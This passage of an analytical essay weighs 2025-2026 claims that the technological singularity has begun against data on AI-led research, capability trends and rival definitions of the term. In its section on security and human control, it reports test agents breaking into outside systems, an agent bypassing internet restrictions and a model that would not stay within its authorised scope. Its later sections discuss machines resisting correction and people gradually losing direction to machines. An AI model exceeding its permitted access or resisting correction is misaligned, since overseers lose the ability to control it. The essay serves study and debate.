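| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| January 2026 | Musk | "We have entered the singularity" |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "In the foothills of the singularity" |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
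| August 2026 | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | The world entered the singularity on 1 January |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" |

Over these 21 months, people went from describing the singularity as something ahead to describing it as something they were living through. In January 2025 Altman would not say which side of it the world was on, according to *נקודת האל-חזור*, published a year later by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. The following month Musk said humanity was at the edge of it, a remark quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* by the mathematician Klainerman (2026). By August 2026 Stripe's founders were dating its beginning to New Year's Day of that year.

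Kurzweil had also thought of the singularity as a period, but he placed it well after machines match people. For Good and Vinge, the singularity follows from the first machine more intelligent than any person. The newer statements rest mainly on the speed of change, so the speakers can say it began in a year when people still led most of the research.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He gave his fullest account in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, a year before the podcast. He argued that people get used to each advance so quickly that even enormous changes feel manageable. For example, people are amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they want to know when it will write a novel. He expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes much as before, but with far more intelligence and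 energy available to them.

He described three feedback loops. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster. The money that AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more AI. Later, people might build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary methods, and those robots would mine the materials, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. He called the first loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said it differed from a system updating its own code fully autonomously.

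In this version, people still decide much of what gets done. Altman thought that once machines could carry out almost any plan, good ideas would be in short supply, and people who had ideas but lacked the skills to build them would do well. Society would also have to agree on broad limits to what users may do.

Altman's argument has the same problem as Kurzweil's knee of the curve. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but that was as true in 1925 as in 2025, so it can't show that a takeoff has started. The only sign he offered that the world had crossed an event horizon was the larval loop of AI self-improvement, which he said still needed people.

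His forecast that 2026 would bring systems that can work out new insights has been largely accurate, and mathematicians now have hundreds of AI-written manuscripts to check. He was less definite about robots that do real-world tasks, which he thought might arrive in 2027.

On the *Relentless* podcast, Altman said that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about over lunch, though not very seriously. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes neither say this nor define the singularity. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, concluded that Altman was making a claim about the word "singularity", not about a new capability.

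### Musk, Hassabis and Stripe

Musk's statement of January 2026 was a reply to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. According to Kikar HaShabbat, Holz had written that AI coding tools let him finish more projects in one holiday than in the previous decade. His account is good evidence that one programmer became much more productive, but Holz still chose the projects. Musk's July post answered a message about recent advances in AI. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* presents the post as agreement with Altman, but Musk's post appeared three days before the podcast episode.

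Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. His word "foothills" suggests that the singularity is still ahead, and Shivam reports that Hassabis called current AI agents a dress rehearsal. Shivam places the remark after Google's developer conference in May, while Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, places it on a Stanford University podcast. Hassabis may have used the phrase on both occasions.

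Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, distinguished human-level AI from the singularity, two ideas that the others tend to merge. In March he said that AI had in effect already reached general human-level intelligence. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". These views are compatible because a machine that matches people need not be able to improve itself.

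The Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that they had been running the business since January on the assumption that the singularity had begun. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Unlike the others, they had business figures to point to, which Stripe gave to Kahn:

- The number of companies incorporating through Atlas, a Stripe service for founders, more than doubled.
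- New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent in a year, the largest jump the company has seen.
- The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

All three figures describe Stripe's own customers, so part of the rise could come from founders choosing Stripe over its rivals. The Nasdaq Economic Institute's analysis of official data, which Kahn also cites, found a smaller change across America. The number of one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents doing work that founders would once have hired people to do.

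If that explanation is right, machines are taking over execution in small businesses. A person still decides to start each firm and chooses what it will sell. More firms and faster sales also don't show faster invention, which was the core of the claim for every earlier writer from Good to Kurzweil.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made the most careful case. He gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok and published the text two days later. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. He believed that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence" that it had begun.

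Like Bloom and colleagues, he started from the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. He argued that AI can now supply some of the extra research labour, most obviously in software, where he considers it more capable than the vast majority of engineers. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He expected the same to happen in the sciences, and listed early signs:

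- In mathematics, AI systems have proposed solutions to famous open problems, often supplying the central insight.
- In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI largely designed are in clinical trials.
- In robotics, AI systems can increasingly run laboratory equipment on their own.

Clark thought it profound that all of these rely on the same underlying technology, and in most cases on a single model. If so, one better model could speed up many fields at once, unlike a better microscope or telescope.

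The examples are strong evidence that AI now contributes to research at the frontier, but weaker evidence that science as a whole is speeding up. A drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through years of trials in patients. Clark himself predicted that the general acceleration would happen "in the coming years".

Clark quoted Vinge's line that progress will be much more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". He adopted the claim of faster progress but did not show that greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. On a panel the day before, he had referred to "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job", according to KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). However, outperforming most software engineers falls far short of Vinge's standard, a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual and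 creative dimension.

Clark's own forecasts show how far his definition is from Good's. In a conversation before the lecture, which Wisdom of Crowds recorded in New York, he said that AI might begin to design its own successors this decade, and named 2028 when pressed. The Decoder (May 2026), in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, reported that he put the odds of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He therefore places the start of the singularity about two years before the self-improvement loop that was supposed to cause it.

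Clark and Altman also sell the technology they are describing. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* cites media reports that Anthropic was preparing, at the time of the lecture, to offer shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion. Clark acknowledged that he was both narrating events in AI and helping to cause them. His evidence still counts, but his interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources as well.

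### How researchers replied

A reporter asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, whether he thought the singularity had arrived. He answered, "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral. Russell pointed out that Altman had recently said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Altman can't expect that and also believe that machines have already taken over the research.

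This reply counters ABC News's reading of Altman, but Clark could agree with it, since his definition concerns the pace of science. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected that kind of definition. "Rapid progress," he said, "is not itself the singularity." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. His complaint is accurate about the posts and podcast remarks but unfair to Clark, who gave his lecture later.

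Bostrom thought current systems show the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lack continual learning. He compared working with them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day on the job. A language model generally remembers nothing from earlier work unless someone stores notes for it or trains a new version. The improvement therefore requires a training run, which people currently plan and pay for.

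Bostrom also compared the singularity to a large black hole, whose horizon a traveller crosses without noticing. If the comparison holds, Altman's feeling that "this is the moment" and a sceptic's feeling that life goes on as normal are both poor evidence about whether the singularity has begun.

Some of the argument was about security, after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. James Barrat, who had reported Good's late pessimism, agreed with Altman and said AI had "slipped from our control". Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science that the break-ins happened because the tests were set up incompetently (*Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*).

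Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group took a position between them. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*) that losing control of an AI system would be one part of the singularity. The other would be AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge likewise saw a system pursuing the score its developers had told it to pursue. In the terms set out earlier, the agents briefly escaped control but had no independence in direction.

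Klainerman made the most detailed case against the claimed self-improvement loop. He pointed out that "self-improvement" covers several different achievements. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had designed the method it used to learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests each change. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model inside it. Klainerman accepted that the last two systems improve part of what they use to improve themselves, but he denied that either comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

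He compared the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components, but reactions that succeed alone may fail when other compounds are present, so the parts don't keep one another going. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring a working loop from a list of working parts, but it fits the starting point less well. AI laboratories already have a working research process that includes people, and machines can take over one job at a time while people do the rest. Chemists who start from raw ingredients have no such process to modify.

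Klainerman also asked what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or general relativity. He doubts that faster work within an existing framework ever produces a new one. Even if he is right about that, he may be wrong about the singularity, because the loop might not need a new framework for some time. Chipmakers, for example, kept Moore's law going for decades mostly by improving one kind of device.

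TechCentral cited two South African experts, the investment executive Steven Boykey Sidley and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. Both judge whether the singularity has begun by whether AI can improve AI. Sidley expects Claude to design and write the next version of Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges", and thinks this process has started, but Rosman does not think it has. Developers now publish figures directly relevant to their disagreement.

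### How much AI research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading, which it notes as a limitation.

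The share is rising fast, but two measurements are too few to show how it will continue. If it keeps gaining 25 points every six months, Claude will lead about half of the work in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-curve, with the odds of Claude leading a given piece of work multiplying by the same factor every six months, Claude will lead more than 90 per cent by then.

As in the ten-day project, the remaining work limits how much a share of 26 per cent can speed up the whole. If Claude did 26 days of a 100-day project instantly, the other 74 would remain, and the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. This comparison is rough, because the index doesn't measure time and Claude also helps people with the work they lead. But it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that there has been no sustained twofold speed-up.

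Claude's share of the code is much higher. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing most of the code is different from leading a quarter of the research, because leading research includes deciding which experiments are worth coding, and in most cases a person still decides that.

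AI models do best where people supply a clear measure of success. Shivam reports that on one Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview sped up training code by an average of about 52 times, compared with about 4 times for a skilled person. In another experiment, Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety closed 97 per cent of the available gap in performance, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models still had large weaknesses in choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

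In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on work closer to ordinary science. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

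Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since, but the contrast with the Anthropic experiment is still useful. When agents can use a score to check whether they are improving, they can try thousands of variations and keep what works. An open-ended question has no such score, so the agents have to judge whether a result matters and whether the evidence supports it.

On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks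 that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the same month Russell took from Altman's remarks.

The two companies' measurements agree more closely than their executives' statements do. Machines now carry out a large and growing part of AI research, while people choose most of what to work on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is true in the weak sense that each generation of AI helps to build the next. The figures do not yet support Sidley's stronger claim that people have only a marginal role.

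### Whether progress is speeding up

Solomonoff's successors showed that a loop of AI improving AI accelerates growth only if the gains from each round outpace the rising difficulty of the next. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of progress made in months. Two long-running measures of AI ability give a rough idea of how far current progress is from that.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tadepalli used the other measure, METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do.

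| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The pace has stayed about the same: Epoch's September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months. In an explosion of the kind Chan and colleagues describe, a 17-point gain would take a month or two.

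Progress therefore seems to have sped up in 2024 and kept that faster pace. The choice of scale limits what this proves, as it did with Chalmers's measures of intelligence. A steady gain in points might correspond to exponential growth in something else, such as the amount of useful work a model can do. But if the loop had begun to accelerate progress strongly in 2026, the index would probably have started to rise faster than in 2025, and there is little sign of that.

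METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time would keep falling. Later estimates were longer, at about four months, although they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), used the horizon at which systems succeed 80 per cent of the time, and METR had meanwhile corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent.

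Mythos Preview had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's chart is the best-known measure of AI progress, but when the executives made their declarations in July, it could not show whether the time horizon was still doubling on schedule or much faster.

Another possible sign is how often companies release new models. Shivam cites *Forbes* data on the gaps between releases of Anthropic's leading models. The first gap, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, was 444 days, and the next two were 186 and 73. Each was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, the next three would have been about 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many releases would have followed within about seven weeks of the end of the 73-day gap. Ord's Zeno condition describes this pattern.

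The gaps between releases stopped shrinking at that rate. In 2026 they have averaged roughly 60 days, which looks more like the minimum generation time that Ord expected. Even this comparison may make progress look faster than it is, because companies decide when to release partly for marketing reasons. A company can publish two small improvements where it once waited for a large one.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer sceptical of the intelligence explosion, asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) why it was not visible in the data. On his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks have been flat. Stanford's monthly tracker also showed no decisive evidence in July of a transformation in the wider economy.

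Mathematics comes closest to what Clark described. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians expect to need months or perhaps years to work through and understand the proofs. Some are grieving for their profession, while others see plenty left to do. Many of the manuscripts come with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct. But he thinks the point of mathematics is to explain, and he objects that a proof found by examining a vast number of cases may establish a fact without explaining it.

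If the singularity means that people struggle to keep up, there is a good case that mathematics has reached it as of October 2026. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the answer. Earlier generations of mathematicians had already posed the famous problems, so the machine was answering questions that people wanted to settle.

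### Whether people can still stop it

The developers of the most capable systems stopped parts of their work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, although the event horizon metaphor implies that nobody can turn back.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic (August 2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India,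 September 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The training runs stopped when people decided to stop them. So the process that Altman, Musk and Clark described was not independent of human control when they made their statements. According to TVN24, Clark said in Bangkok that he considered AI still under human control, but thought only a few years remained to put proper safeguards in place.

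The pauses are weaker evidence of what would happen without warning, because a company can switch off a training run quickly only after it notices that it needs to. TechCentral points out that OpenAI took days to identify its own agents as the source of July's best-known break-in.

A long halt by the whole industry would be harder, because each company would have to trust its rivals to stop too. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at the leading laboratories asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research begins to move too fast for the institutions that monitor it. One of the researchers, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic, for example, had already dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing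 development* (February 2026).

In September Anthropic proposed that the leading companies agree on a way to pause together. At the IMF panel in October, the fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and hit the crowd. Clark replied that it was worse, more like racing at night with cars that may not have brakes. He added that companies could not be the only ones to make these decisions.

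## What the formulations share and where they conflict

Von Foerster's equation and Clark's lecture both put a singularity in 2026, but the equation is about world population and the lecture is about the pace of science. The other formulations differ almost as widely.

| Formulation | What accelerates | Trigger | Independence claimed | Date | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population | None beyond growth itself | None | November 2026 | Population growing without limit |
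| Good, 1965 | Machine intelligence | The first ultraintelligent machine | Execution, including design | Probably before 2000 | Machines leaving human intelligence far behind |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Research on computers | Human-level machines for sale | Execution | 5 to 22 years after the trigger, depending on spending | A research community many times its human size |
| Vinge, 1993 | Progress led by superhuman minds | Any superhuman intelligence | Direction and control | 2005 to 2030 | People no longer being the most capable inventors |
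| Kurzweil, 2001 to 2024 | All technology, above all computing | A threshold on an existing trend | Independence from people who don't merge with machines | 2045 | A year's new computers having a billion times the capacity of all human brains |
| Clark, 2026 | Science and technology | AI adding to research labour | Part of execution | 2026 | People struggling to keep up |

Every formulation in the table involves something accelerating, which helps explain why people treat them as one idea. But they differ in what accelerates and in the role it plays in the argument.

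### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 1998 post reprinted by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took part in the same discussion, later sorted the competing views into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

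| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about a world with minds cleverer than their own | Vinge |
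| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can create minds that are cleverer still | Each improvement sets off more than one other on average, so intelligence surges far past the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If technology is accelerating, superhuman minds will arrive sooner, and those minds could improve themselves and make the world stranger.

Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law past the first superhuman machine to predict the computers of 2099. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such prediction, and the strong explosion claim implies that this one is wrong, because superhuman designers would improve chips much faster than people did. The event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky didn't say so explicitly. If nobody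 can predict anything about a world of superhuman minds, nobody can predict that their intelligence will surge.

The event-horizon claim is the easiest of the three to give up. Yudkowsky illustrated it by saying that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who can't guess the next move can still expect Deep Blue to win, and Vinge had adopted a weaker claim by 1998.

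The conflict between smooth curves and an explosion is more serious, because the two forecasts can't both be right. Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029 but doesn't expect the singularity until 2045. That 16-year gap is far too long for the strong explosion claim, and an explosion within weeks of 2029 would break the trend on which Kurzweil based both dates.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He had done so himself in a 1996 essay quoted by Chalmers. The essay combined the regular doubling of computer speeds with machines that design their own processors, and it predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked it obsolete.

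### Sandberg's nine meanings

Two years after Yudkowsky's post, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, included accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon, which match Yudkowsky's schools. The other six were:

- **Self-improving technology:** better tools speed up the development of the next tools, whether or not anyone becomes more intelligent.
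- **The emergence of superintelligence**, by any route and at any speed.
- **A phase transition** to a new form of organisation, as when single cells evolved into many-celled organisms.
- **A complexity disaster:** growing interconnection brings larger rewards and more instability, until a crisis forces a change.
- **An inflexion point:** the moment when progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow.
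- **Infinite progress** within a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible.

The two classifications disagree about whether to include the inflexion point. Yudkowsky wanted each school to have premises and a conclusion, and he rejected it as only a definition. Sandberg included it because he was collecting the meanings people actually used. Yudkowsky seems to have dismissed it too quickly, because Modis argued from the S-curves common in nature that the pace of change peaks at about the present. Another researcher, D. J. LePoire, fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint, which by this definition is the singularity of physics, at 1925.

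Yudkowsky and Sandberg also classify Vinge differently. Yudkowsky placed him in the event-horizon school and called that school's meaning the original one, because Vinge had coined the word. But Ulam's sentence, which describes acceleration, is 25 years older than Vinge's first article on the subject. Sandberg found several meanings in Vinge's 1993 essay alone, and he read its account of faster progress as a restatement of I. J. Good.

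The intelligence explosion is the best-known argument for a singularity, but it has the least mathematics behind it. Sandberg labelled 18 groups of models and historical studies by the meanings of "singularity" they involved. He labelled fourteen as accelerating change and none as an intelligence explosion. He noted this shortage and thought it might be the hardest problem in the field, because such a model would need some account of how superhuman minds work. Seventeen years later, Ord found the same gap in newer models.

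### A defence of one concept

Some writers have tried to keep the singularity a single concept. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described it as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", brought on by accelerating technology. This definition covers nearly every version, but it would also cover the Industrial Revolution.

Eden (2016) offered a more demanding definition in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project. He argued that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He used "discontinuity" to mean a turning point that people living before it cannot see past, like the event horizon of a black hole.

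Good's and Vinge's accounts fit this definition well. Kurzweil's fits less easily, because he expects superintelligence but projects smooth growth. The accounts agree partly because the definition's terms are loose. Eden allows the discontinuity to last anything from a few hours to several decades, and the acceleration may be in intelligence, the price of computing, economic output or the flow of energy through a system. Two theories can therefore meet the definition and share no predictions.

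Eden then called the singularity "an ambiguous term", because it could refer to machines that threaten humanity or to people who use technology to overcome disease and ageing. He also discussed the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special discontinuity. Chaisson regards the arrival of superintelligence as one more step in a cosmic increase in complexity, no more important than earlier ones.

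Chalmers recognised a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He reserved the word for what he called its core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, with or without any increase in speed. This definition helps critics know which argument to attack, but it makes Kurzweil's central claim, about a trend that began long before computers, a separate subject.

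### Three roles for acceleration

Kurzweil measures past acceleration and extends it into the future as evidence that the singularity is coming. But as Sandberg pointed out, studies of historical growth assume that the singularity is part of a process already under way. They probably can't confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, which would start only after someone builds the right machine.

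In Good's and Vinge's accounts, machines take over invention first, and progress speeds up as a result. Slow growth would count against their view only if it continued after the takeover. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky likewise treats the intelligence explosion as a different thesis from a general speed-up in technology or the economy.

The finite-time models define the singularity by acceleration. Von Foerster's and Solomonoff's equations have a singularity because a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, whatever the cause. Clark also defines the singularity by pace, but he requires only that people struggle to keep up.

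Some economists reject models that produce infinite results. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for example, ruled out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time, and concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objected that a model can describe several centuries well without holding forever. He also found that economists usually chose equations that prevent explosive growth. The lack of singularities in standard growth theory therefore partly reflects the assumptions economists chose.

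People who treat acceleration sometimes as a trend and sometimes as the result of machines taking over research can count the same evidence twice. By Epoch AI's measure, AI progress sped up in 2024, and a follower of Kurzweil could reasonably cite this as part of a trend. Attributing it to machines taking over research is much harder. By Anthropic's measure, Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February 2026, nearly two years after the speed-up began.

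Acceleration also depends on who is measuring the time. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay assumed that computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the machines experience them. Outside observers would see computing speed grow without limit within four years, as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model. The machines would experience an endless series of two-year doublings and never reach a singularity. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) examines the singularity from the outside and from the inside as separate questions. A definition based on acceleration therefore implicitly assumes an observer who still runs at the original speed.

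### Machines in charge while progress slows

Machines could overtake people without any acceleration. If the least able adult scores 90 on some scale of ability and the most able scores 110, an AI that starts at zero and gains ten points a year would match the least able adult after nine years and the most able two years later. Observers would probably report a sudden leap, because people notice small differences between one another more readily than large differences between weak machines. Sandberg called this scenario a linear takeover and quoted Vinge's answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as people: "Yes, but only briefly."

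Progress could even slow down after machines take over research. In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed stock of computers, machines do all the research on their own software. Each time they double its efficiency, they work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes three times as much work because the easy ideas are gone. Each doubling therefore takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. The table compares the machines with a human team that starts at the same speed and never gets faster.

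| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for the machines | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 38 |
| Years for the human team | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 19,683 |

The assumption of three times as much work is pessimistic but plausible. It corresponds to returns on software research of about 0.63, which is within three of the six published ranges that Tadepalli collected.

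Machines drive progress in this laboratory, and they would carry on as before if everyone in the world stopped working for a month. People couldn't usefully take the work back either, since the fifth doubling alone would take them a lifetime. If independence from people defines the singularity, then it has happened here.

Good would be right that people need not invent anything more, but wrong about the intelligence explosion. Vinge's two claims of 1998 would hold if the machines were more intelligent than people, because neither is about speed. If the machines were only cheaper and faster, the result would be closer to what he called weak superhumanity. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would fail, and there would be no finite-time singularity.

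A slow takeover would also be easier to miss, because anyone watching for rising growth rates would see them fall and might conclude that nothing important had happened. A slow takeover would be safer in one respect, because people would have years to notice and correct a fault, but the extra time wouldn't help if the machines resisted correction.

The slowdown might not last. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. It expects machines to take over software work first and chip production last. Chip production also has the longest delays, because it requires new factories. If software improvements alone can't cause an explosion, all three together might. Suppose the machines in the laboratory also learned to double their computing power each time they doubled their efficiency. The amount of research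 they could do would then quadruple with each doubling, while the difficulty would still only triple. The doublings would take 1 year, then 9 months, then about 7 months, and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years.

### People in charge while progress accelerates

Technological progress can accelerate without machines becoming independent of people. In Kremer's account, population and technology sped each other up for most of the past million years, and people made every invention. Machines could contribute to such a process without directing it. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases in which people still do almost all of the work.

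In the ten-day project, one day of human decisions keeps the speed-up below tenfold. That limit applies only if each decision always covers the same amount of work. Suppose a research council makes 200 decisions a year, and machines carry them out. In the first year, each decision improves the council's technology by 0.05 per cent. Better machines let the council approve larger projects, so the gain from each decision doubles every year.

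| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Gain from each decision | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Growth over the year | 11% | 22% | 49% | 122% |

The growth rate roughly doubles each year, although the council works no faster than before. If its members took a month off, progress would stop for that month once the machines had finished the projects already approved. The council could also refuse any project or change the goal, so people still direct and control the work even though they no longer carry it out.

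Very fast growth in which people still produce the new designs would satisfy the core claim of Yudkowsky's accelerating-change school, and probably Clark's definition too. For Good and Vinge it would be impressive but ordinary progress, because machines would not have replaced people as the source of new designs.

A fast pace might still feel like a break with the past. In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney predicted "social shear", in which laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and some people would race ahead while others held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put to use. If he was right, struggling to keep up can't by itself mark the start of a singularity.

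The council's position would also become harder to maintain. By the tenth year, each decision would have 512 times the effect it had in the first. Members who once checked every step would have to rely on summaries, probably written by the machines. If they approved a plan to "improve medicine" rather than a design for a new drug, they would leave nearly all the choices to whoever carried it out. The council could therefore gradually lose direction to the machines without ever voting to give it up.

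This is one way acceleration encourages independence, though acceleration doesn't require independence. Independence can in turn cause acceleration by removing the wait for human decisions. But on Ord's account of an explosion, growth becomes steady again once generations can't get any shorter, so an observer who knew only that progress was steady couldn't tell whether the takeover had yet to begin or was already complete.
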